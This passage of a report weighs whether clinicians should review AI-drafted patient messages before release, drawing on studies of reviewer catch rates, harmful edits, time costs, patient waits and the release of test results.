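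Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses repeated a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. The formats produced errors in different cases, so they can't be compared exactly. But in the sepsis study, too, physicians shown several options did no better than those working alone. Both results cast some doubt on the FDA's earlier view that clinicians are more prone to automation bias when they see a single answer than when they see a list.

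Explanations of the AI's advice don't reliably protect clinicians from its errors either. In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, also summarized in *AI Consilium*, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

#### Flags for doubtful or missing content

Flagging specific sentences looks more promising than relying on a model's stated confidence, which is a poor guide to its errors. Bedi and colleagues' CARE system uses a second model to estimate how important each source sentence is and whether the summary covers it, then highlights sentences that seem important and missing from the summary. The researchers set the thresholds on earlier documents to keep the average share of unflagged omissions below a chosen limit, such as 15%.

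In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, the share of omissions brought to clinicians' attention rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with highlighting, without adding review time. The share that clinicians detected themselves rose less, to 60.3%. The 60.3% figure is the safer guide for a clinic because highlights don't help patients if reviewers ignore them.

Flags also add to the clinician's work. In long, heavily condensed records, CARE highlighted 62% to 72% of the source sentences, so a clinician checking them all would read most of the record. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that ranks likely omissions instead. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 hospital summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten and both confirmed 2.8, so reviewers may disagree about which omissions matter. Portal messages are much shorter, so the same methods should produce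 fewer flags there.

#### Required checks

A box that says "I have reviewed this message" adds little beyond an extra click. More specific instructions helped AI reviewers in a study by Fox and colleagues, whose company runs automated checks of AI output. They removed known facts from clinical notes and asked language models to find the faulty notes. With a general instruction to look for problems, the best model flagged about 8% of them. A prompt that told the model to list the facts in the consultation and check the note for each one raised this to 37%, with a similar rate of false alarms.

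Biro's physicians caught errors at roughly the same rate, so a second AI is no substitute for the reviewer. The AI also performed differently on notes from commercial products, flagging 85% of those with a confirmed omission but also 44% of those in which the researchers found no fault.

The same principle could work for people. The screen could list each symptom the patient mentioned and have the physician check whether the reply deals with it, instead of whether the draft is safe. For the child with ketoacidosis, the physician would have had to look at each warning sign. This is an inference from tests on machines, so a clinic should try it on a small scale before requiring it for every message.

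#### Planted test errors

A clinic can repeat Biro's method by occasionally adding drafts with known errors to its own inbox. This is the most direct way to measure the share of errors its reviewers catch. It may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, though this is unproven.

The test messages should come from invented patients so that no real patient waits for a reply. The software must block planted errors from leaving the system, whatever the reviewer does. The errors should include missed emergencies as well as wrong doses. An error should count as caught only if the reviewer fixed or stopped it, because some physicians in Biro's study edited the surrounding text but left the error in.

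A clinic needs about 85 test results to estimate a catch rate of about one third to within ten percentage points. Ten clinicians could provide these over a few months by each reviewing nine drafts with planted errors. Nine drafts are far too few to judge one clinician, so early results are better for comparing screen designs or workloads than for disciplining anyone.

### Warning signs in the logs

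Planted errors will always be a small sample, but the software can time every approval. A 103-word draft takes about 26 seconds to read, so it is a warning sign if a clinician regularly approves drafts of that length in much less time. A long review time doesn't prove careful reading, because the clinician may have left the draft open while answering the phone.

The share of drafts sent unedited, like the high acceptance rate for g-AMIE's messages, is harder to interpret, because better drafts raise it too.

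In a 2024 pilot at UC Davis Health, physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-written visit notes unedited, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026). That isn't alarming, since physicians who assessed a separate set of notes reported no concerns about 68% of them. The differences between physicians deserve more attention, because one changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Some of this variation reflects specialty, as ear, nose and throat doctors edited much more than family doctors. A clinic should therefore compare reviewers who handle similar messages. Taylor recommends tracking unedited and heavily edited notes over time for signs of changing vigilance.

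The logs can also provide an upper limit on the catch rate, because a reviewer can't have caught more faulty drafts than they edited, held or replaced. If 5% of drafts are faulty and a reviewer intervenes in 2% of all drafts, their catch rate can't exceed 40%, and it will be lower if some of those interventions only changed the tone.

To find out how many drafts are faulty, the clinic needs another clinician to review a random sample of the original drafts without seeing the first reviewer's changes. That clinician will miss some errors too, so the measured error rate is probably too low and the ceiling on the catch rate too high. It also helps to include messages from patients who later phoned back, came in urgently or went to the emergency department, but the clinic should count these separately, because mixing them into the random sample would make errors look more common than they are.

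## When reviewers make good advice worse

Reviewers can also harm patients by changing correct drafts, which is the basis of a serious objection to review before release. If the AI is right more often than the clinician, a clinician who replaces its advice whenever they disagree lowers the accuracy of the advice the patient receives to the clinician's own.

### Four things that can happen to a draft

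The table shows what would happen to 1,000 drafts in review if 5% were faulty and the reviewer caught a third of those but introduced errors into 2% of the sound ones. "Changed" covers only edits that fix or introduce an error, so a sound draft that was just given a friendlier greeting counts as left alone.

| | Left alone | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound draft (950) | 931 patients get good advice | 19 patients get advice that the reviewer made worse |
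| Faulty draft (50) | 33 patients get the AI's error | 17 patients get corrected advice |

Review raises the number of patients who get faulty advice from 50 to 52. It does more net harm when the model is better. If only 1% of drafts are faulty, the reviewer fixes about three of the ten errors and spoils about 20 sound drafts, so 27 patients get faulty advice instead of ten. To avoid adding errors overall at that rate, the reviewer could spoil no more than about one sound draft in 300.

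The number of faulty messages is only a rough guide to harm. A reviewer who catches a missed heart attack but worsens two other drafts by deleting an optional blood test from each has still done more good than harm. But worsened drafts are a problem. In the g-AMIE trial, for example, edits lowered diagnostic quality more often than they raised it.

A clinician who is less accurate than the AI can still improve its advice by overriding it mainly when it is wrong. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and the clinician, working alone, would be right in 70. If the clinician overrides the AI in five cases, of which the AI got one right and the clinician gets four right, patients receive good advice in 93 cases. To judge reviewers, a clinic therefore needs to know which drafts they change, as well as how accurate they are on their own.

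### Virtual urgent care at Cedars-Sinai

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, compared an AI's advice with physicians' decisions in real visits. The visits were through Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic that the Los Angeles health system Cedars-Sinai offers with the technology company K Health. Patients first answered about 25 questions in a chat. The AI combined their answers with their health records and gave the physician a ranked list of diagnoses, with suggested prescriptions, tests and referrals. The physician then saw the patient by video and made the final decision.

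This AI combined prediction models trained on health records with rules from medical guidelines, so it worked quite differently from the language models that draft portal replies.

The study covered 461 visits in June and July 2024 for respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. Four physicians with at least ten years' experience graded the AI's advice and the treating physician's decisions for every visit where the two differed and for a sample of the rest. They rated the AI's advice optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%. They considered the AI's advice potentially harmful in 2.8% of visits and the physicians' decisions in 4.6%.

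The judges used four grades. The table counts "optimal" and "reasonable" as sound, and "inadequate" and "potentially harmful" as faulty.

| | Physician's decision sound | Physician's decision faulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI's advice sound | 70.9% | 15.2% |
| AI's advice faulty | 8.3% | 5.4% |

If the physicians had been editing the AI's advice, they would have fixed about 61% of its faulty recommendations, much higher than the catch rate in Biro's simulation. But they would also have spoiled about 18% of the sound ones, so the share of patients with faulty advice would have risen from about 14% to 21%.

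The physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, though, and nobody recorded whether they did. Some may have rejected good advice, but others may have made their decisions without reading it.

The study may also overstate the AI's lead. K Health paid for it, and its employees took part in the judging. The judges could tell which advice came from the AI, and they had transcripts of the visits but no video, so they couldn't see what the physician had seen. The researchers chose symptoms on which the AI had already done well. They also left out 133 visits in which the AI had withheld most of its advice because it was unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department. A physician's judgment may matter most in those visits.

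The AI's lead also varied by symptom. For urinary symptoms, the judges preferred the AI's advice in 40.8% of visits and the physician's decision in 9.2%. For respiratory symptoms, the figures were much closer, at 15.9% and 11.7%. Urinary symptoms made up a fifth of the visits but accounted for nearly two thirds of the AI's overall lead. One mistake the judges described was failing to order a urine test for a patient with repeated infections. A physician could fix that after a simple reminder, without handing the decision to the AI.

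### Microsoft's comparison with physicians

The gap was much larger in a study Microsoft published in Science on October 22, 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that work on a case like a panel of doctors. It starts with limited information, then asks questions and orders tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

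The study compares MAI-DxO with physicians who diagnosed the cases themselves instead of reviewing its answers, so the results can't show which answers they would have changed. That matters because the effect of review depends on which answers the reviewer changes. On the emergency cases, a physician who replaced every AI answer would have cut accuracy from 80% to 47%, while one who intervened only when the AI was wrong could not have lowered it.

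Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) also points out that the physicians were not specialists working together, as specialists often do on cases this hard. According to 박's Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess found that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on records of actual emergency patients. These results suggest that many reviewers will be less accurate than the system they check, which makes the objection to review more plausible, but they don't show how often those reviewers would make good advice worse.

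### An AI that checks the clinician in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, reverses the roles by having an AI tool called AI Consult check clinicians' decisions. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Each time they finish part of a patient's record, AI Consult reviews it in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Patients never see the tool's advice. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but they don't have to follow it.

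*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the AI tool. Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. After a month of getting used to the tool, clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

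That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI, so their standard was strict. OpenAI funded the study and selected the raters, and the tool ran on its GPT-4o model.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had AI said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the calls.

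A later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes more directly. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, with funding from the Gates Foundation. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and coming to harm through a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, treatment failure was estimated to be less likely with AI, but the result was still compatible with no effect.

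The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a small improvement. Kenyan family physicians rated clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans higher when the clinicians had the AI tool. The tool seems to improve decisions, but any short-term benefit to patients is probably modest.

The same trial also shows how clinicians respond to good advice. Expert physicians examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had ignored the advice in only 232, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it. A reviewer could similarly make a draft worse by keeping most of a recommendation but dropping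 an essential part.

Clinicians also accepted bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda used an earlier version of the tool. The AI gave harmful advice in 115 of these encounters, and 67 of its harmful recommendations appeared in the final records, so clinicians kept out only about four in ten. In another 118 encounters, clinicians' initial notes contained a risk that was completely gone by the final version. Making clinicians defer to the AI more often would have helped some of these patients and harmed others.

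### What clinicians can add

Defenders of review reply that clinicians know things the AI doesn't. The Cedars-Sinai study measured some of this. Its judges explained their grades for 111 visits where the AI and the physician scored differently and at least one made faulty recommendations. In 6.2% of these visits, the physician did better because the patient's story had changed between the chat and the video call, for example through a contradictory answer about shortness of breath. The study didn't measure what a doctor learns from treating the same patient for years.

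Physicians can also examine the patient. In 4.4% of the 111 visits, they corrected the AI's diagnosis after seeing something on video, such as a mouth infection or a burst blood vessel in the eye. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a Penda clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's heart. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. AI Consult can't listen to a heart, but Njeri credits it with helping her find a problem she would have missed on any other day.

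These are good arguments for having a clinician see the patient, but much weaker ones for having a clinician check a draft in an inbox, because that reviewer hasn't examined or questioned the patient. If the reviewer suspects something is missing, calling the patient will often do more good than rewriting the advice.

Clinicians may also be better at judging what is feasible. At Cedars-Sinai, the most common reason for preferring the physician's decision was that the AI had sent someone to an emergency department unnecessarily. A Penda clinician complained that AI Consult gave red alerts for injections even for patients whose notes showed they were vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down, a case where overriding the AI was clearly reasonable. The Penda studies didn't measure how often clinicians overrode it for practical reasons, or how often those reasons were good. In the Boston study's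 comparison, the clinicians' plans were more practical than AMIE's.

None of these studies tested whether responsibility improves a clinician's edits. Patients have good reason to want someone accountable for their care, but that person's edits may still make the advice worse. A reviewer who knows they will be blamed for a mistake might check more carefully, but might also add tests that protect the reviewer more than the patient.

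### Rules for overrides

A clinic can try to prevent harmful edits while still letting reviewers override the AI. None of these studies tested whether the rules below improve reviewers' edits, so a clinic should try them on a small scale first.

#### A reason for changing the advice

The software could prompt reviewers for a short reason whenever they change a diagnosis, test, drug, dose, referral or level of urgency, but it shouldn't when they only change the tone. The reason should be something another clinician could check, such as "the patient told me by phone that she is pregnant" or "we can't do this scan here". If the menu includes "clinical judgment", busy reviewers will probably choose it every time. If the patient has already seen the AI's advice, the clinician can also use a specific reason to explain the change.

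Penda's experience suggests that requiring clinicians to click on an alert is not enough to make them act on it. At the start of the study by Korom and colleagues, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Among clinicians who could see them, the rate fell to 20% after Penda made the alerts faster and more reliable, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues.

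The software also has to record whether the reviewer saw a warning. During the first month at Penda, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because the software did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged alerts.

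A clinic should be careful about rewarding reviewers for agreeing with the AI, since they may then accept more of its bad advice too. It would be better to have other clinicians judge a sample of each reviewer's overrides and tell the reviewer how many were justified.

#### A second opinion on risky changes

A second clinician is most useful when an edit makes the advice less urgent or removes a test, referral or warning. Reviewers should be free to make advice more urgent on their own, for the same reason the AI should be. Sending every disagreement to a colleague would take too much time. At Cedars-Sinai, the AI and the physician differed on at least one point in 43% of visits.

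The second clinician should see both versions without being told which one the AI wrote. Even this may not settle the disagreement. The judges at Cedars-Sinai needed a third opinion in 114 of the 199 visits where the AI and the physician had disagreed. Penda's raters also agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors. If two clinicians can't agree about a draft, one of them should call the patient, who may have the missing information. If the second opinion doesn't arrive in time, the reviewer can release the more urgent version.

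#### A check of the edited draft

Penda's software runs the AI again after a clinician changes the record, so the clinician can see whether the problem is gone. A drafting tool could do the same after an edit and warn the reviewer that the new version no longer includes the advice to get a urine test. This would catch some accidental deletions in a few seconds.

The warnings have to be rare enough for reviewers to take them seriously. In early tests at Penda, missing details in the patient's history triggered red alerts too often, and Penda had to relax the threshold. An AI that made a mistake in the original draft may also flag the reviewer's correction, so the reviewer must still be able to send the edited version.

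#### A clinic's own count of spoiled drafts

A clinic can find out how often its reviewers make good drafts worse by having other clinicians compare the original and final versions of a random sample of edited messages, without knowing which is which. These clinicians should see the patient's message, the chart and anything the reviewer learned by phone. Otherwise, they may mark a good edit as a mistake because they don't know what prompted it. The clinic should count the results separately for each type of message, since the same reviewers might improve advice about new symptoms but make advice about routine tests worse.

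## What review costs in clinician time and patient waiting

Review takes clinicians' time and makes patients wait, even when it improves every draft. Clinicians' inboxes are already crowded. Patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*). Office visits rose too, so the messages don't seem to be replacing appointments.

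Whether review saves or adds clinician time depends on what it is compared with. Reviewing a draft might take less time than writing a reply from scratch, but compared with sending the AI's reply directly, review adds all the time the clinician spends on the message. At the Dutch hospital studied by Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, that was a median of 153 seconds when the clinician kept a good part of the draft. Almost all the research compares review with writing from scratch, so a clinic can use it to judge whether a drafting tool saves time overall, but not how much time the review requirement adds. The 40% saving in the g-AMIE simulation comes from a third comparison, with a whole consultation by text.

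### Faster replies when clinicians use the draft

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) studied 75 professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024, using audit logs that automatically record what each person does in the health record software. Overall use of the drafts was 19.4%. It rose from 12% to 20% as the health system improved the model's instructions.

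Using a draft shortened response time by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. These figures imply a typical response time of about five minutes. Patients usually wait much longer than that for a reply, so the study seems to have measured how long staff worked on a message.

The professionals chose which drafts to use, and probably used more of them for simple messages that would have been quick to answer anyway. Some of the 20 seconds may also come from their checking the facts less carefully than someone writing from scratch would. The audit logs can't separate these explanations.

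The software also drafted replies to messages that didn't need one. In New York, it wrote a draft for every message, though 80% of messages got no response. The 19.4% is probably a share of replies, in which case staff used only about four of every 100 drafts.

The researchers couldn't tell from the logs whether staff read the drafts they didn't use. They estimated that reading a draft adds 135% to the time spent reading the patient's message alone.

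At the Dutch hospital, drafts shifted clinicians' time from writing to reading. Clinicians who kept more than a tenth of the draft took 53 seconds before starting their reply and 74 seconds to write it, while those who chose a blank reply took 34 and 88 seconds. Total times were about the same, at 153 and 157 seconds. Clinicians who started from the draft but threw most of it away had the longest median time, 171 seconds, though the paper describes total times as similar across the groups.

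*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that measured time savings were inconsistent across studies, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch, even if it takes just as long.

### A day of 100 replies

Suppose a clinic answers 100 messages in a day, each with an AI draft. Staff use 20 of the drafts, saving 20 seconds on each, and read and discard the other 80. If a patient's message takes 20 seconds to read, an extra 135% is 27 seconds, which is also about the time needed to read a 103-word draft.

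- Time saved: 20 × 20 = 400 seconds
- Time lost: 80 × 27 = 2,160 seconds
- Net loss: 1,760 seconds, or about 29 minutes

A clinician who answers 20 messages a day would lose about six minutes, but one who answers all 100 would have a large addition to their workload. Primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages of all kinds, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*.

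With these assumptions, drafts save time overall only if staff use more than 27/47 of them, or about 57%. No group in the Stanford pilot reached that share. Garcia and colleagues report that primary care pharmacists used the highest share of their drafts, 44%, while primary care nurses used 11%.

The weakest assumption is that staff read every discarded draft to the end. In the San Diego study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds among physicians who got drafts immediately, and from 21 to 22 seconds among physicians without the tool. If each discarded draft adds only five seconds, the 80 of them add 400 seconds, which is what the other 20 save, so the clinic breaks even on time.

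Five seconds isn't long enough to read most drafts properly, although some physicians may have done more of their reading while editing. Discarding a draft after a glance is efficient, but errors can reach patients when a reviewer sends one after only a glance. A clinic therefore shouldn't try to recover the 29 minutes by asking reviewers to read faster.

The researchers in New York suggested producing drafts only for messages where staff are likely to use the draft, such as basic questions. The third row of the table shows what this might save if the software picks out 25 promising messages and staff use 16 of the drafts.

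| Drafts produced | Used | Discarded | Extra time per discarded draft | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 27 seconds | 29 minutes lost |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 5 seconds | no change |
| 25 | 16 | 9 | 27 seconds | 1 minute saved |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | none | 7 minutes saved |

Better targeting removes nearly all of the loss, but even perfect targeting saves only about seven minutes per 100 replies. Saving much more would require drafts that need less work. The messages with the most usable drafts are also likely to be routine ones, where review prevents the least harm.

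### Why drafts need so much editing

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much work a draft leaves for the clinician. They collected 146,000 exchanges between primary care patients and clinicians at a rural US health system connected with Dartmouth. They set aside about 144,000 for training models and took their test messages from the rest. The health system didn't allow the models to answer live messages, so no clinician edited one of these drafts and sent it to a patient.

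Instead, the researchers compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. Another model matched the two texts sentence by sentence. This gave precision (P), the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall (R), the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. Each draft's score was 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both P and R are high.

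The best commercial model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a list of the themes that clinicians' replies usually cover. On average, its precision was 0.20, its recall 0.43 and its score 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. About four fifths of what it wrote had no counterpart in the clinician's reply, so most of the editing would have been deleting text.

When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, editing fell by only 24%. The clinicians were all experts, so medical errors can't explain most of the differences between their replies. They disagreed about what to include, such as whether to tell patients what to do if things got worse. Some thought these instructions burdened patients more than they helped. Drafts from a model with better medical knowledge might therefore need almost as much editing.

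Models without special training or instructions asked about symptoms in only 2% of their replies, compared with 36% for clinicians, and this difference does matter for safety. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and had constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medicine might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

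The same announcement says physicians may spend more time editing drafts than writing their own replies. This is possible, but the study measured edits rather than time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and coauthor of the study, guesses that a draft would help substantially only if doctors had to edit less than 30% of it. The tested models fall far short of that, though they are now more than a year old.

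Seegmiller and colleagues recommend adapting the AI to each clinician's preferences. This should reduce editing, but a draft that sounds exactly like the reviewer may be harder to question. If the model is trained on a doctor's old replies, it could leave out the same things the doctor does.

Edits also differ in how long they take. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarizes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of what physicians changed. Individual messages took the longest when physicians edited a clinical interpretation, but scheduling edits took the most time overall because there were so many.

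For example, 40 scheduling corrections at 15 seconds each take ten minutes, while three clinical corrections at two minutes each take six. A clinic could eliminate many of the scheduling corrections by giving the drafting tool access to the appointment calendar, but should be much more cautious about shortening the clinical ones, because the clinician is there to correct the AI's interpretation.

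Using a different model may also help. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians judged that drafts from two models managed by their own institution needed less editing than Epic's. The test covered only 51 selected messages and relied on clinicians' impressions of the editing effort, so a clinic would still have to time its own staff.

### How long the patient waits

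A draft that takes 30 seconds to review may first sit in an inbox for a day, so faster review may not get the patient a reply sooner.

The largest study of turnaround time, *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026), covers 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center between March 2023 and May 2025. Turnaround time was 8.6% longer after the hospital introduced Epic's drafting tool in December 2024, but 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft.

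The 29.5% figure probably overstates what drafts can do because, as with the New York figure, clinicians decide when to use them. The 8.6% figure avoids that problem because it includes every reply, but other changes during those months could also have slowed replies. The study does not support the idea that simply turning on a drafting tool will shorten patients' waits.

Patients' waits can grow much faster than reviewers' workload. Suppose messages arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in order, taking two minutes each on average. The standard queueing formula gives the average wait as the review time multiplied by b/(1 − b), where b is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, patients wait eight minutes on average. At 95%, they wait 38 minutes. Real waits are far longer because most reviewers also see patients and don't work overnight, but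 they still rise steeply as reviewers get busier, so a clinic that wants quick replies has to leave its reviewers some spare time.

Reviewers don't always work in order. The clinicians observed for *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* tended to deal first with messages they could finish quickly. One skipped a message because it required looking through the patient's chart, planning to return to it later. This clears an inbox efficiently, but messages that require checking the chart are also more likely to contain a serious problem. If the AI's drafts make easy messages even easier, the difficult ones could be delayed further.

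### What happened when hospitals stopped holding test results

Little direct evidence exists on how waiting for a clinician to approve AI advice affects patients. The nearest large-scale evidence comes from the release of medical test results. Many US hospitals used to hold results for several days so a doctor could see them first. Most now post them as soon as they are final.

The change came from the 21st Century Cures Act's ban on information blocking, which means doing something likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. A healthcare provider breaks the rule only if it also knows the practice is unreasonable. The rule took effect in April 2021, and providers that violate it can now lose some of their Medicare payments.

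The rule sets no deadline for posting a test result. But the federal health IT office has advised that a general policy of delaying laboratory results so clinicians can review them first would probably count as interference. A clinician can hold a particular patient's result to reduce a risk to someone's life or physical safety, but not just because they expect the news to upset the patient.

Some states have restored a delay for sensitive results. The federal rule allows this because a delay required by law isn't information blocking. Kentucky and Texas require a delay of roughly three days for certain results that may reveal cancer or a genetic marker. California generally requires a professional to discuss some results with the patient before they appear online, including results that reveal cancer or a hepatitis infection.

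A state law that delays a result by three days gives the doctor time to phone, but the result appears afterward even if nobody has called. California requires the doctor and patient to talk first. For a patient with a new cancer diagnosis, this comes closer to ensuring a conversation before the result appears, but the wait can be longer if the doctor is hard to reach.

The information-blocking rule probably doesn't cover an unreleased AI draft that no one has relied on, though it wasn't written with such drafts in mind. A clinic that files drafts in the patient's chart, or uses them to make decisions about care, has a weaker argument for withholding them when the patient asks. A clinic should get legal advice before deciding where to store drafts.

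#### Preference, worry and extra messages

Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results Through an Online Patient Portal*, surveyed 8,139 portal users at four US academic medical centers. About 96% preferred to get their results immediately, including 95% of those with abnormal results. Seeing the result before hearing from a clinician increased worry for about 17% of people with abnormal results and 5% of those with normal ones.

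Many people who found the experience worrying would evidently still choose it. But fewer than one in five of those invited answered the survey, and almost all who did spoke English as their main language. Everyone invited already used a portal, and people who would rather hear bad news from a doctor may be less likely to look at results online or to fill in a survey about it.

Immediate release also creates work. Steitz, Sulieman and colleagues (2021) examined records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in *Association of Immediate Release of Test Results to Patients With Implications for Clinical Workflow*. After the hospital began releasing results immediately, the share of results that patients saw before their clinicians did rose from about 10% to about 40%. The number of messages patients sent within a day of looking at a result roughly doubled, and many patients were now waiting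 for someone to explain their results.

#### Where the comparison with AI advice fails

Waiting for review can bring the patient better information when an AI draft is wrong and the reviewer is able to fix it. Holding a blood potassium result for two days so a doctor can look at it can improve how the patient hears about it, but the doctor usually can't make the number more accurate, even if the laboratory made a mistake.

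The comparison is closer for a radiology report, which contains a specialist's interpretation. But a qualified person has already signed that report, so a patient who bypasses their own doctor by reading it early is not relying on AI alone, as they would be with an unreviewed draft.

A test result also doesn't usually include advice. Someone who sees a slightly high potassium value may worry and write to the clinic. If an AI wrongly tells a patient to stop a heart medicine, the patient may do so before anyone can correct the mistake. The survey covered whether people would accept some worry in exchange for speed, but not whether they would accept a higher chance of wrong advice.

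The 96% therefore isn't good evidence that patients want unreviewed AI advice. The findings on test results do suggest that clinics shouldn't delay information just to spare patients worry, though bad news may still call for a conversation.

### Explanations that arrive after the result

AI-written explanations of test results combine the two cases, because the patient often already has the measurement and is waiting for the interpretation. In 2025 Stanford Medicine introduced a tool that drafts these explanations for its doctors, who review them, edit them if necessary and send them to patients.

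Each hour of review is another hour that patients wait for an explanation of a result they already have. Patients who get tired of waiting can paste the report into a public chatbot, so slow review may leave them with an unreviewed answer from an AI that has less information about them.

A reviewer can compare a draft explanation of a test result with the result itself, so a wrong number or a high value described as low should be easy to spot. The meaning of the number is harder to check. Creatinine is a measure of kidney function, and many laboratories would report a value of 1.1 milligrams per deciliter as normal. But if the same patient's value was 0.6 last week, it has almost doubled and their kidneys may be injured. A draft that says "your kidney test is normal" would match the laboratory's label but could still be dangerous. The reviewer therefore needs to see earlier results and the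 reason for the test as well as the latest value.

A clinic could reduce the wait by letting doctors write explanations of likely results when they order a test. For example, a doctor could write that a normal cholesterol result means no change in treatment. The software would send that explanation to the patient only if the result fell within limits the doctor had chosen, and would send any other result for review. This wouldn't suit a scan for suspected cancer, where even a reassuring result may need a discussion of what to do about the symptoms.

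The Columbia study offers a little evidence that drafts help with questions about results. When such questions arrived during the day, clinicians who used drafts were 3.67 percentage points less likely to reply after hours, according to Yesil. This finding doesn't show whether the clinicians' explanations were correct, and the after-hours results changed with the definition of working hours.

### Deadlines, fallbacks and urgent messages

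A clinic that requires review should set a deadline for it, based on how quickly the patient could get worse. In the decision rule's chest example, review stopped being worthwhile once waiting did 1.44 units of harm. If harm builds up at a quarter of a unit an hour, which is only a guess, the limit is just under six hours. A message that arrives at 10 p.m. would exceed that limit before the clinic opened.

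The time limit for review must therefore include nights and weekends. If a clinic promises to review messages within eight working hours, one sent on Friday evening can wait until late on Monday. The clinic should track how many messages miss the deadline as well as the average wait, because one long delay for a patient with a new symptom can be hard to see in an average that includes a hundred quick replies about refills.

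Overnight review needs someone on duty, or clinicians may end up doing it from home. At Columbia, when patients wrote outside working hours, using a draft made clinicians 4.52 percentage points more likely to reply outside working hours too. Patients benefit from getting an answer the same evening, but a clinic shouldn't rely on doctors giving up their free time to provide it.

A deadline can also make review worse. If reviewers know that a manager will get a warning at five o'clock, some may approve several drafts without reading them at ten to five. A clinic can look for clusters of very fast approvals just before the deadline. If it finds them, it should add reviewers or stop sending low-risk messages for review.

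When the deadline passes, the software should keep holding the draft and assign the case to a named clinician on duty with the authority and time to phone the patient. The patient should get a short note that the reply is late, with the expected time and a number to call. The note can go out without review because it contains no advice about the patient's condition. If the clinic has nobody available at night, it should tell patients so before they start writing and direct them to a staffed phone line.

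Advice to seek emergency care shouldn't wait for any deadline. It can go out at once, with an alert to a clinician, while the rest of the draft stays in the queue.

AI can also help decide which messages a clinician should read first. Yesil (2026), in *LLMs Triage Urgent Patient Portal Messages Match Cloud Performance*, reports that language models can screen effectively for urgent portal messages, even when they run locally instead of in the cloud. A clinic could let such a model move messages up the queue but not remove them or extend their deadlines. If the model missed an urgent message, a clinician would still see it by the ordinary deadline.

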